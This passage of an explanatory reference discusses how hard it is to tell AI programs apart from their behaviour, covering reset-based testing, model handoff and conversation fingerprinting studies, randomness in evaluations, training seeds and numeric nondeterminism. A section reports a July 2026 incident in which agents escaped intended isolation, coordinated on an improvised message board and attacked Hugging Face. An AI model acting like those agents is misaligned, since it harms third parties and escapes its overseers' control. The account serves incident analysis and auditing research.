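After resetting the copies, the tester also has to give them the same history, for example by feeding them invented results. If the copies go back to ordinary use instead, they will get different results again, and one pair in five will again have diverged permanently after two trials. Two copies of a program that makes no random choices must respond identically to identical results, so any difference in their responses would show that the programs differ.

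Controlling the results also lets the tester choose informative ones. Suppose the tester reports a success for A, a success for B, and then a failure for A. The averaging program will take B on its fourth turn, while the program that sticks with its first winner will take A. This distinguishes the two programs within four turns, which years of watching one copy might not do.

Another way to equalise the histories is to transfer the stored knowledge from one system to another. If a copy that always takes A switches to B after receiving the four numbers from a copy that always takes B, the numbers explain the difference in behaviour.

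These remedies depend on control that outsiders often lack. A customer of an AI service can start a new conversation, but can't restore the weights the company used last month or clear everything its servers have stored. Only someone who can supply the results that two systems receive can give them the same history. The fleet manager could set both vans' estimates back to 25 minutes, but couldn't make Monday's accident happen again for the blue van without a simulator. Copying knowledge requires access to the store, and privacy rules may prevent an operator from handing over a history containing customers' messages.

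Testing a system after a reset shows how it behaved when it was new. The copy in use may behave differently by now, which affects how often an auditor has to repeat the work.

### Machines that nobody can reset

In *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences* (1993), Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire adapted Angluin's learning procedure to machines that cannot be reset. They used a *homing sequence*, a fixed series of inputs whose outputs show which state the machine ends in.

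With the box whose lamp lights on every third press, an observer who arrives partway through the cycle needs only one press to work out the box's position, and knows it from then on. The observer looks at the lamp before and after the press. If the lamp goes from lit to dark, the box is now one press past the lit state. If the lamp is dark both times, the box is two presses past. If it goes from dark to lit, the box is back at the start.

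A homing sequence has to establish which state the machine ends in, but not which state it started in. Moore's three-state machine is therefore easy for Rivest and Schapire's purpose, because a single press always brings it to a known state, even though its starting state can become permanently impossible to determine.

The learner doesn't know a homing sequence at first, because it doesn't know the machine. It starts with a guess and enters that sequence before each question. When the outputs match an earlier set, it assumes the machine is in the same state as it was then and continues Angluin's procedure from there. It records the answers separately for each pattern of outputs. If the answers recorded for one pattern can't all come from one state, the sequence was too short to tell two states apart, and the learner extends it.

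The method still needs Angluin's teacher. It also places two conditions on the machine, which must have finitely many states and be able to return to the parts the learner wants to study. The A-or-B program meets neither condition, because its counts keep growing and it never returns to an earlier state. Once A has failed and B has succeeded, the tester can't make the program take A again, because even a thousand failures in a row leave B's average slightly above zero. The tester can find out what that copy would have done if A's first trial had succeeded only by resetting it, testing a fresh copy or inspecting its internals.

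### Language models that continue another model's work

A language-model *agent* is a language model that can take actions, such as searching the web or buying something. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) notes that many systems keep an agent's identity in stored information outside the model's weights. This suggests that a new model could take over without changing the agent. The agent's behaviour after the change determines whether this works, because its description of itself may not match what it does.

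In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) in effect tested copying knowledge between systems. They gave agents long series of tasks in shopping, travel planning and web search, where later tasks depended on earlier ones. After about a quarter, half or three-quarters of the series, a second model took over and received the first model's full history, including its written reasoning. They compared this with the second model doing the same remaining tasks after handling the earlier ones itself. The two conditions therefore had the same weights but different histories.

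In one shopping example, a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, bought the right items at first, but then typed short search queries and bought a wrong one. When it instead inherited the history of Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model that had made the same correct purchases, it typed more detailed queries and bought the right item. Across the shopping tasks, inheriting the larger model's history raised the small model's success rate by about 35 percentage points. An observer comparing the small model's two runs could easily have concluded that they came from different models.

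The effect also worked in the other direction. With its own history, the larger model mentioned the budget and checked its work more often than the small one while shopping. After it inherited the small model's history, both habits fell almost to the small model's level. Choi and colleagues measured such changes with the formula

shift = (v_inherited − v_own) / (v_source − v_own)

where v is the average of some feature, such as the number of words in a search query. The three averages belong to the second model with the inherited history, the second model with its own history, and the model that wrote the history. If the second model normally uses four words per query, the first uses ten, and the second uses seven after the change, the shift is 3/6, or 0.5. A shift of 0 means that the inherited history made no difference, and a shift of 1 means that the second model now matches the first.

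Part of the improvement could have come from inheriting a better situation, such as a basket of correct purchases. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs in which every earlier task had the same outcome, right or wrong. The gap in ability between the two models still had a correlation of 0.91 with the change in the second model's performance, compared with 0.93 for all runs. Both figures probably overstate the connection, because the researchers calculated the gap and the change by subtracting the same baseline score. Histories with the same outcomes can also differ in other ways. The changes in working habits are better evidence that the models were following the examples in their histories, although they don't prove that these habits caused the changes in success.

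Summarising the history made the second model less likely to adopt the first one's habits. When the small model took over from the larger one, using a summary instead of the full text cut its average success across the three kinds of task from 28.6% to 14.7%. When the larger model took over from the small one, a summary raised its average from 23.7% to 29.9%. So the full text contained something that a summary mostly left out, and whether this helped depended on which model had written it. Habits carried over less in web search, where long documents and automatic shortening may have left less of the first model's reasoning to follow. All the models in the experiment make their full reasoning available, so the results may not apply to the main commercial systems, which don't.

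### Conversations that change how a model writes

Ordinary chat shows a similar effect. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, studied how continuing a conversation that another model began affects a model's fingerprint. One model wrote the first four replies of an eight-turn conversation and a second model wrote the rest. A separate program had written the user's messages in advance, so they were the same whichever model replied. Tian then ran the second model's first reply through a classifier trained to tell eleven models apart by their writing.

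When a second model took over a conversation, the classifier's score for the earlier author was 6.5 *logits* higher than when the second model replied in a conversation of its own. Logits measure odds on a logarithmic scale, and an increase of 6.5 multiplies the odds by more than 600. The classifier recognised 87% of replies by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 as not coming from the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 when Haiku wrote the whole conversation, but only 54% when Sonnet had written the first four replies. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash following Sonnet, the figure fell from 97% to 72%. It fell only from 98% to 92% when DeepSeek followed OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the pair of models.

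The second model was mostly picking up style. It wasn't copying sentences, since only about 1.3% of DeepSeek's eight-word sequences appeared in the earlier text. When another model paraphrased the earlier replies, the shift shrank by 2.7 or 4.3 logits, depending on which model paraphrased them. When the earlier replies had the same content but a third model's style, the second model moved towards the third. The shift was still present six turns after the author changed.

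A record of behaviour can therefore point to a model that is no longer running, but a model's own traces can also remain. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) could still distinguish closely related models, including adapted versions of the same base model, though less reliably after they altered the surface of the text. In Tian's experiments, the classifier still identified more than half of Haiku's replies.

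Conversation history can also make a model look like a different one when no other model is involved. When asked for a random digit in a new conversation, Google's Gemma-3-27B answered 3 in 94% of cases. Late in a long conversation of its own, it answered 7 in 77% of cases. An auditor who had collected reference answers only from new conversations would have wrongly reported a different model in every long session with Gemma and in 28% of those with Sonnet. A standard statistical comparison did no better, rejecting each of nine genuine models at least 55% of the time.

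Tian's remedy is to give the genuine model the same history. The auditor sends it the conversation so far four times, then ranks the reply under test among the four new ones by how much it resembles the genuine model's writing. If the same model wrote all five replies with the same settings, the tested reply is equally likely to take any of the five places. It will come last one time in five by chance, so a single turn is weak evidence, but it will do so on four turns in a row only once in 625. On two commercial models, the four-turn test wrongly rejected 5.6% of genuine sessions and detected 81% of sessions in which another model had taken over.

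This remedy works only for an auditor who has the whole conversation and access to the genuine model at about the time the conversation took place. In an earlier run, Tian collected the reference replies two to four days late, and the test rejected 3 of 24 genuine Sonnet sessions. If a company has changed or withdrawn the model, nobody can make the comparison.

### The agents that joined an attack in July 2026

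In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages on an improvised board. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, working with a researcher from Redwood Research.

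Most of the 1,200 agents ran the same internal research model, and agents with these same weights both joined the attack and stayed out of it. A search for agents that had used the board found 1,074 on the internal model and 122 on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran the internal model and about 5% ran Sol. Even if every Sol agent stayed out, well over 300 agents on the internal model must have stayed out too.

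But the split of 700 to 500 is a poor measure of how differently identical copies behave. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it, so this group included at most about 50 of the 500 non-participants. The rest were among the other 670 or so agents, some of which had finished before the attack and so could not join.

The agents also had different tasks, budgets and starting times, and they had read different messages. In the formula's terms, they shared the program and the weights, but the rest of K, the inputs x and the random draws r varied. METR describes one agent that decided the activity was malicious and stayed away, and another that kept attacking but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. Either decision could have come from something the agent had read, its task or a random draw, and the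 published record doesn't separate these causes.

The incident is better evidence that shared experience makes agents behave alike. Once other agents could see on the board that one agent was able to read files on a Hugging Face server, participation rose quickly from about 20% to over 90%. Some of the agents that joined ran Sol, so an observer who knew only that an agent had taken part couldn't have told which model it ran.

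It also shows how a reset can be incomplete. The agents' containers sometimes crashed and returned to an earlier state, which erased the agents' recent memory but not the messages on the board. One agent later found messages that it had written but did not remember sending. Resetting that agent for a test without also clearing the board would have left part of its experience in place.

A controlled test would restore many copies of one agent to the moment before it read about the attack, give them all the same messages and count how many joined. The tester could then repeat this with one message changed. METR couldn't run this test, because OpenAI had deactivated the internal model after the incident and restricted access to it. The existing counts are also approximate, because the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts and considered those agents often unreliable.

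## How random search limits what a single run shows

Many programs make random choices on purpose, often because they have too many possibilities to check. A single copy of an agent could join an attack or not by chance, so counting how many restored copies join is more informative than watching one.

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. The game has about 10^171 possible positions, compared with about 10^50 in chess. Kandiah, Georgeot and Giraud (2014), in *Move ordering and communities in complex networks describing the game of go*, describe how *Monte Carlo* programs handle this many positions. To judge a move, the program plays it and then finishes the game with random legal moves for both sides. It does this thousands of times for each move, uses the results to give each move a value, and plays the one with the highest value. More advanced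 versions store the positions they reach in a growing tree, and play more random games from moves that have done well so far or whose value is still uncertain.

### Why two runs choose different moves

Suppose a program must choose between two moves. Move X wins 55% of random games and move Y wins 50%, but the program can only estimate these figures by playing. It plays the same number of random games for each move and picks the one with more wins, or picks at random if they tie.

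| Random games per move | Chance that a run picks X | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 52% |
| 100 | 76% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 98% |

With ten games per move, X is ahead by only half a win on average, and luck can easily reverse that lead. With 1,000 games, X is ahead by 50 wins on average, while luck typically shifts the lead by about 22. The average lead grows in proportion to the number of games, but the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number, so runs with more games agree more often. If the gap between the moves were half as big, the program would need about four times as many games for runs to agree as often. If both moves won exactly 50% of random games, two runs would agree half the time however many games they played.

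Two runs with small budgets disagree almost half the time, so an observer who compares them could easily conclude that they come from different algorithms. A large budget mostly removes that danger, but it also removes the evidence that the program is random. If every run picks X, the observer can't tell the search from a program whose only instruction is to play X.

### One run as one draw

In the formula (y, K′) = P(K, x, r), the random draw r can still vary when the program, its knowledge and the input are fixed. A randomised program in a given state is therefore characterised by its *output distribution*, the probability of each possible output, and one run is one draw from it. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe a language model's reply as a sample from a distribution before the random numbers are fixed, and as the only possible reply once the random numbers,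 the weights, the text so far and the details of the computation are all fixed. An auditor might therefore be able to check a run by replaying it with its recorded seed.

One run per task can be a poor measure of what an agent can do. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents 60,000 times on 500 software problems, ten times per problem for each agent and setting. One agent, built on a model called DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. The researchers estimated that it would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. So for many of the problems, one success or failure is weak evidence of what the agent would do next time. Two runs of the same agent on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their text and went on to try different solutions.

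Some tasks give more consistent results. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) gave ten language models 28 tasks with particle-physics software, five times each. In 82.5% of model-task pairs, all five results were the same. *SWE-Proof* (2026) had models fix software and prove the fix correct. When the models received a precise specification, only 4% to 6% of problems had mixed results over four attempts. But on half the problems, a model that had to write a faithful specification itself could succeed on one attempt and fail on another.

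Total scores vary less than individual results, because good and bad luck on different tasks partly cancel out. Even so, when Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent ten times, its overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A new agent that scores two points higher in a single run may be no better than the old one. The researchers recommend calculating in advance how many runs a comparison needs.

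### How many runs it takes to tell two programs apart

Suppose an observer knows that a system runs one of two programs. The first picks option A 50% of the time and the second picks it 60% of the time. The observer runs the system n times and counts how often it picks A. If the share is above some cut-off between 50% and 60%, the observer concludes that the system is running the second program.

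If a program picks A with probability p, the share of As in n runs has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n) around p. For a 5% risk of wrongly deciding for the second program, the cut-off must be 1.645 standard deviations above 50%. For a 5% risk of wrongly deciding for the first, it must also be 1.645 standard deviations below 60%. The gap between the two programs therefore has to hold both distances, which gives

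n = [ (z₁√(p₁(1 − p₁)) + z₂√(p₂(1 − p₂))) / (p₂ − p₁) ]²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two programs' probabilities of picking A, and z₁ and z₂ are both 1.645 for 5% risks. With 50% and 60%, the two square roots are 0.5 and 0.49. Their sum times 1.645, divided by 0.1, is about 16.3, and the square of that is about 265 runs. The cut-off is then about 55%, so the observer decides for the second program after 146 or more As.

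Small differences take many runs to detect, because halving the gap between two rates roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. Telling 50% from 55% takes about 1,080 runs, and telling 50% from 51% takes about 27,000. Telling apart the planners from suppliers A and B, which sent new vans north 50% and 80% of the time, would take only about 25.

These figures assume that the observer knows both probabilities beforehand. An observer who has to estimate both by comparing two sealed systems needs about 530 runs of each system to tell 50% from 60%. The runs also have to be independent. If all 265 use the same seed, they will all produce the same choice and be no more informative than one run.

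The calculation also covers only one yes-or-no feature of the output. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^94 possible continuations of 20 tokens, so nobody can estimate the probability of each. An observer has to count something simpler. In *Forty Questions*, for instance, Parikh (2026) identifies commercial language models by how often they give each one-word answer to questions such as "Name a bird".

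### Programs that change with every run

The 265 runs must all start from the same state, but a system that learns is in a different state after each run. Suppose a van's program keeps a score for each of two roads, and both scores start at 1. Each day it picks a road at random, with probability proportional to the road's score, and then adds 1 to that score. On the first day it takes the north road with probability 1/2. If it does, the scores become 2 and 1, and it takes the north road the next day with probability 2/3.

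Mathematicians call this process *Pólya's urn*. Over time, the share of northward trips settles at a value between 0% and 100%, and every value is equally likely. After 265 days, the van is as likely to have gone north 10 times as 130 times.

Suppose a second program works the same way but starts with a score of 3 for north and 2 for south, so that it goes north on the first day with probability 60%. An observer who wants to know which program a van runs might watch it for 265 days and apply the cut-off of 146. They would be wrong 45% of the time if the van runs the first program and 39% of the time if it runs the second. The test was supposed to be wrong 5% of the time, but that figure assumes 265 draws from one distribution, and the van made each choice from a different one.

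Watching the van for longer would hardly help, because its later choices depend mostly on what it has already done and very little on its starting scores. Even an observer who knew both programs and applied Bayes' rule to every trip, starting from equal probabilities, could never become more than 64% sure that the van ran the second program. They could become more than 64% sure that it ran the first, but only if it happened to take one road far more often than the other.

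The first choices of 265 new vans would be enough for the original test, and so would 265 first choices from one van that the observer reset each evening. But if there is only one van and nobody can reset it, it makes only one first choice, so the observer can't collect the sample the formula requires, however long they watch.

Starting a new conversation mostly resets a language model, but not an agent. Hydari and Iqbal explain that each step of an agent's work can change its conversation history, its memory and the files or databases it uses, so sending the same request again may not repeat the first run. Web pages can also change between runs, even if the seed is fixed. To get a proper sample, the tester has to restore the agent's surroundings as well as its memory, for example by replaying recorded web pages.

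### Random seeds in training

Training usually starts a network with random weights and presents the examples in a random order, so a different seed produces different weights from the same code and data. Testing a trained model many times reveals its output distribution, but that model is only one of those its training could have produced.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed how much this can matter in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies all began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples.

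On new sentences similar to the training examples, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. The researchers then used sentences designed to expose shortcuts. One type swapped the subject and object, so the correct answer was, for example, that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Scores on this type ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would have given 50%. The copies with very low scores probably used the rule that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words.

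An auditor who saw only the results of the familiar test would have thought the copies were interchangeable. If the auditor had instead compared a copy that scored 0% with one that scored 66%, they might have wrongly concluded that different training programs had produced them. However, the copies varied this widely on only one of the six main categories of unfamiliar sentences.

Recent studies find less variation in average scores, especially for larger models. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 training runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found mostly consistent results with a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. After a period of growing apart, larger models became more alike again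 late in training, but smaller ones never did. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds gave average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5.

But seeds can still matter in larger models. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion weights, more than three times as many as the largest in *PolyPythias*, and found that accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly between seeds. Accuracy still varied greatly when the researchers kept the order of the data fixed and changed only the starting weights.

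An average can also hide a skill that some seeds produce and others don't. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) randomly reset the last layers of the model Qwen2.5-0.5B and retrained it, 80 times with each mixture of data. When 10% of the data consisted of multiple-choice questions, the retrained models split into two groups. One group never learned the answer format, so it scored near 0% on a multiple-choice test. The other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. With more than 20% of such questions, all 80 learned the format. A model three times the size learned it reliably at 10%, but with fewer questions to learn from, whether it learned the format still depended on the seed.

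Seeds also continue to mislead researchers who compare training methods. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a model trained with one seed seemed to improve steadily with more training data, by 14 test items in 1,000. When scores were averaged over three new seeds, the results for different amounts of data were within one item of each other. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that changing the seed moved a model's score about twice as much as would be expected from the choice of test questions. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports a result much like the BERT result. The seed that gave a speech-recognition model its best score on familiar recordings gave it the worst score on a different collection.

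Such studies are hard to run on the largest models because each training run costs too much, so Zhao and colleagues retrained parts of existing models. An outsider usually sees only one model from each commercial training run, and can't tell which of its behaviours came from the training method and which from the seed.

### Variation that nobody intended

Operators can switch off the random choice of tokens by setting a language model's *temperature* to zero, which makes the program always take the most probable next token. Even then, the same text often gets different replies because of the way computers round numbers.

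Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones.

*LLM-42* (2026) explains why that order changes from one request to the next. Servers save time by processing several users' requests together in a batch, and the chips divide up their additions differently for batches of different sizes. One customer's request can therefore get slightly different probabilities depending on how many other people are using the service. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how this tiny difference changes which token comes first when two have almost equal scores, so the rest of the reply continues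 from a different token. Parikh cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which the model Qwen3 235B gave 80 different replies to 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites evidence that the type and number of chips can also change a model's answers, and that such details of computation can change the outcome of training about as much as a new seed does. In the formula, these details act like an extra part of r that nobody chose and people rarely record.

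Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, measured the effect on commercial services. They planned to use a language model to judge other models' work, and first checked whether its judgements were consistent. They sent it 100 requests to rank ten candidates, then sent identical requests at least 24 hours later. The model returned the same full ranking in 78 cases and the same first choice in 95. They had decided beforehand to trust the judge only if at least 99 full rankings matched.

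To test whether the company had changed its model overnight, Zhu and Zhang repeated the 100 requests five times a day on two days. Full rankings matched in about 80.5% of cases within a day and 80.0% between days, so waiting overnight made almost no difference. Services from four providers showed similar instability, with typical agreement between 74% and 88%.

When Zhu and Zhang ran a model on their own server, with software designed to give the same result for any batch size, agreement rose to 98.7% while the server was otherwise idle. It fell to 89.3% when the server was also handling eight other streams of requests. Heavy use can therefore cause this much variation, although they don't claim that it explains the commercial results. Their tasks also made disagreement likely, because many of the candidates were almost equally good and a full ranking of ten counts as different if any two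 neighbours swap places. The order of any given pair of candidates matched 98.6% of the time.

Even at temperature zero, different replies to the same request don't prove that different models wrote them. Bjarnason and colleagues found that their agents' scores varied at least as much at temperature zero as at the usual settings. Temperature can also affect how well an agent performs. With the simpler of two sets of tools, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of problems at its recommended temperature but only 20.4% at zero. An auditor who sets the temperature to zero to remove chance may therefore measure a distribution of behaviour that ordinary users never see.

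A better approach is to accept the variation and average over it. Zhu and Zhang simulated a judge that combines several rankings of the same candidates into one. Two combined rankings matched exactly about 94% of the time with three calls each, 98% with five and 99.9% with nine. But averaging can't order candidates that are tied. In the earlier part of their study, a third of the groups contained exact ties, and a simulated design with 748,000 calls failed to produce stable rankings in any of 500 attempts.

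## How different programs come to behave alike

Different programs can behave so similarly that observers mistake them for the same one, just as experience and chance can make one program look like several. Some programs give the same results on every possible test of a certain kind, so more tests of that kind can't distinguish them. Insertion sort and mergesort are an example if the tester sees only the sorted lists. Other programs behave alike only in the circumstances where someone has observed them, as the blue and green vans did before the traffic jam.

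### Two networks with the same outputs

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two tiny networks that give the same outputs by different means. Each unit is either on or off, and all the units update together at each step.

In the parity network, each of four units reads the other three and should come on if an odd number of them are on, and go off otherwise. The four units get this right 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. The other network is a chain of four units. Unit 1 reads nothing and comes on at random, and each later unit copies the one before it, correctly about 69.7% of the time. The experimenter sets unit 1, waits two steps and reads the output, which is unit 1 again in the parity network and unit 3 in the chain.

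In the chain, the output matches the input if both copies are right or both are wrong. The probability of this is 0.697² + 0.303², or about 57.8%.

The parity network reaches the same figure in a less obvious way. After one step, units 2, 3 and 4 each hold a result that depends on unit 1's starting value and on two of the others. After the next step, unit 1 holds the combined parity of those three results. Its own starting value has now entered the count three times, and every other unit's starting value has entered twice. Values that enter twice cancel out, so without mistakes unit 1 would return to where it started. Four updates can go wrong on the way, and the output is right whenever the number of mistakes is even:

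½ × (1 + 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70) ≈ 0.578

Each of the four decimals is twice a unit's reliability minus one. The chain's copying rate makes its figure exactly equal to this one.

Both networks therefore return the input 57.8% of the time, whatever state the other units started in. An experimenter who only sets the input and reads the output two steps later cannot tell which network they are testing, however many trials they run. The planners from suppliers B and C present the same problem.

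The two networks match only at that delay. If the experimenter waits one step and reads unit 2 of the chain instead, the probability that the output is on can differ between the networks by 48 percentage points, depending on the units' starting states. After three steps, the largest difference is 7 points. The same kind of test with different timing would therefore tell the networks apart.

Recording the units inside the networks also distinguishes the chain from the parity network. After one step, unit 2 of the chain depends only on unit 1, whereas unit 2 of the parity network depends on units 1, 3 and 4. Even with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, an experimenter who records one interior unit can expect odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct network after about 17 trials, or 95% confidence if the two networks were equally likely at the start. Recording all four units gives the same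 odds after about four trials.

### What the measure of integration shows

He and colleagues chose this pair because the networks differ in *integrated information*, written φ. The quantity comes from integrated information theory, which identifies it with consciousness. Whether that theory is even scientific is contested, but φ has an exact value for a small network, which makes it a useful example of a property that behaviour may not reveal. The calculation has three steps:

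1. Find the previous state and the next state that the network's present state constrains most strongly.
2. Cut the network into parts in every permitted way, replacing each severed connection with noise, and calculate how much of that constraint each cut destroys. Four units allow 150 cuts.
3. Choose the cut that destroys the least per severed connection. Its total loss is φ, subject to a cap that doesn't matter here.

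In the chain, unit 1 has no inputs, so cutting every connection into it removes nothing and φ is zero. In the parity network, the chosen cut severs the three inputs of the least reliable unit, whose output is then random instead of correct 78% of the time. The loss is 0.44 × log₂(2 × 0.78), or about 0.28 bits, where 0.44 is the probability that all four units are correct in a given step. No four-unit network can exceed 1.21 bits.

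The pair is an example of a general result. He and colleagues prove that for any network of this type, and any chosen number of steps, there is a network without loops that has the same input-output behaviour and a φ of zero. They build it by making a copy of all the units for each step. The parity network over two steps becomes three layers of four units, and each layer after the first performs one step of the original's updates.

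Most programmers would call this the same algorithm with the loop written out, yet φ falls from 0.28 bits to zero. A difference in φ therefore shows that two systems are wired differently, but not necessarily that they use different methods. The parity network and the chain also differ in method, since one combines parities and the other copies a value twice.

### Units that nobody records

Suppose an experimenter can set all four units of a parity network but can record only units 1, 2 and 3 one step later. The reliability of unit 4 affects only unit 4's next value, which the experimenter doesn't see. The data are therefore the same whether unit 4 is perfectly reliable or outputs random values.

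If the three recorded units are each right about 82% of the time, φ could be anything from 0 to 1.13 bits. An interval that contains each extreme 95% of the time must contain both at least 90% of the time, so its average width is at least 90% of 1.13, or about 1.02 bits, however many trials the experimenter runs. This is an extreme case, because φ jumps when all four units are exactly equally reliable. With recorded reliabilities of 78%, 80% and 83%, the minimum average width is 0.47 bits, or 0.30 bits if exact ties are excluded.

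Waiting a second step helps, because unit 4's mistakes then affect the units that the experimenter can see. But waiting doesn't help when two units are hidden. In one five-unit network, the hidden units are right 70% and 90% of the time, and in another, 75% and 82%. The three visible units behave identically in both networks, however long the recording, because the hidden units affect it only through the product of their *fidelities*. A unit's fidelity is twice its reliability minus one, so the product is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 in the first network and 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32 in the second. If the experimenter sets one hidden unit by hand, even once, the networks give different results.

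He and colleagues found differences inside trained networks too. They trained 30 small networks to say whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, and all 30 were right about all 64 six-digit strings. To find out which units carried the answer, they paused a network partway through a string, replaced some of its units' values with values from another string, and checked whether the output changed to match. The smallest set for which this worked more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

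The number of components a network appears to need for a task depends on how reliably a set of them must work to count as sufficient. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, the smallest sufficient set for a grammatical task had three components. In five models with the same design, it had two. But the best set of three in GPT-2 small and the best pair in one of the other models each worked 90.5% of the time, so raising the threshold to 91% would have changed both counts. Two networks with different counts may therefore be using the same method with slightly different reliability.

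### Adding on a clock face

A more detailed comparison of methods comes from networks that learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The experiments used 59 positions instead of a clock's 12, so 50 + 20 came to 11.

By 2022, researchers knew that networks could learn to do modular addition using angles. In 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some networks used a different method. They called the familiar method the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

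Both methods begin by turning each number into a point on a circle. On a 12-hour dial, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The Clock adds the angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. A network holds the points as coordinates, so adding angles requires it to multiply coordinates together, using rules such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

The Pizza averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15°, halfway between 12 and 1. Doubling that angle gives 30°, which is again 1 o'clock. In general, the midpoint lies either in the direction of (α + β)/2 or opposite it, and doubling gives α + β either way. The network uses absolute values to get from the midpoint to the answer, so it doesn't need to multiply the two inputs.

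The Pizza fails when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the dial, because the midpoint's distance from the centre, |cos((α − β)/2)|, falls to zero. For example, the midpoint between 10 and 4 is the centre itself, which has no direction to double. Some networks got round such weaknesses by running several Pizzas at once and combining their answers.

Small changes in design determined which method a network learned. Networks with a trainable *attention* mechanism, which lets a network multiply signals from different inputs, learned the Clock, while those with fixed attention learned the Pizza. When Zhong and colleagues varied network width and attention strength, the method changed abruptly at certain settings.

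If two such networks get all 3,481 possible sums right, their answers can't show which method either one uses. Later work has also disputed whether these are really two methods, and the criteria of sameness from the start of this reference lead to different conclusions. The networks compute the same function with different weights. By Pylyshyn's standard of strong equivalence, they also use different algorithms, because the Pizza computes a midpoint and the Clock doesn't. But this depends on what counts as a single step. If "combine two points into one that marks their sum" is a basic operation, the two algorithms count as the same, just as the two versions of Euclid's method became one program on a primitive machine.

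The abrupt changes are a reason to count the Clock and the Pizza as two methods. In Blass's example of sorting stacks of exam papers, mergesort changed into insertion sort without any obvious boundary, whereas here the researchers found boundaries. However, they also found networks with more complicated methods that fit neither description, so the Clock and the Pizza are not the only possibilities.

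Whether the methods count as the same also depends on the purpose of the comparison. They can be treated as the same if the only question is whether networks represent numbers as points on a circle. Someone who wants to predict a network's mistakes should treat them as different, because a network that relied on a single Pizza would be least reliable for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the dial.

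### Agreement that ends when circumstances change

Programs that behave identically in every observed case may still behave differently in others. Moore showed that no finite test of a sealed machine can rule this out. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that even unlimited records may not rule it out if they all come from the same circumstances.

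One example is a medical system that recommends either treatment A or treatment B. Recovery also depends on the patient's blood pressure. There are five equally common types of patient, and only types 1 and 4 have healthy blood pressure. The system has learned exactly how often each treatment works. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them healthy blood pressure.

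The system chooses treatments using a *world model*, a representation of what causes what. The table shows two world models that fit all the existing records. Each entry gives the treatment that would cure that type of patient.

| Type of patient | Without the drug, both models | With the drug, model 1 | With the drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | B | neither | A |
| 3 | A | B | A |
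| 4 | A or B | A or B | A or B |
| 5 | neither | B | A |
| **Recover with A** | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| **Recover with B** | 60% | 80% | 40% |

A system with either model recommends B without the drug. With the drug, a system with model 1 still recommends B, but one with model 2 switches to A. The models match for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already healthy. They differ only for patients whom nobody has seen with healthy blood pressure, so even a million more ordinary records would not distinguish them.

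The two systems might run different programs, or the same program with different knowledge, and the records don't show which.

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a choice in the new circumstances. The observer assumes the worst about one treatment and the best about the other. At worst, B cures only the patients whom the records already show recovering with healthy blood pressure, and none of the rest. At best, A cures all the rest. The observer can rule out A if

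P_B(healthy, recovers) > P_A(healthy, recovers) + P_A(not healthy)

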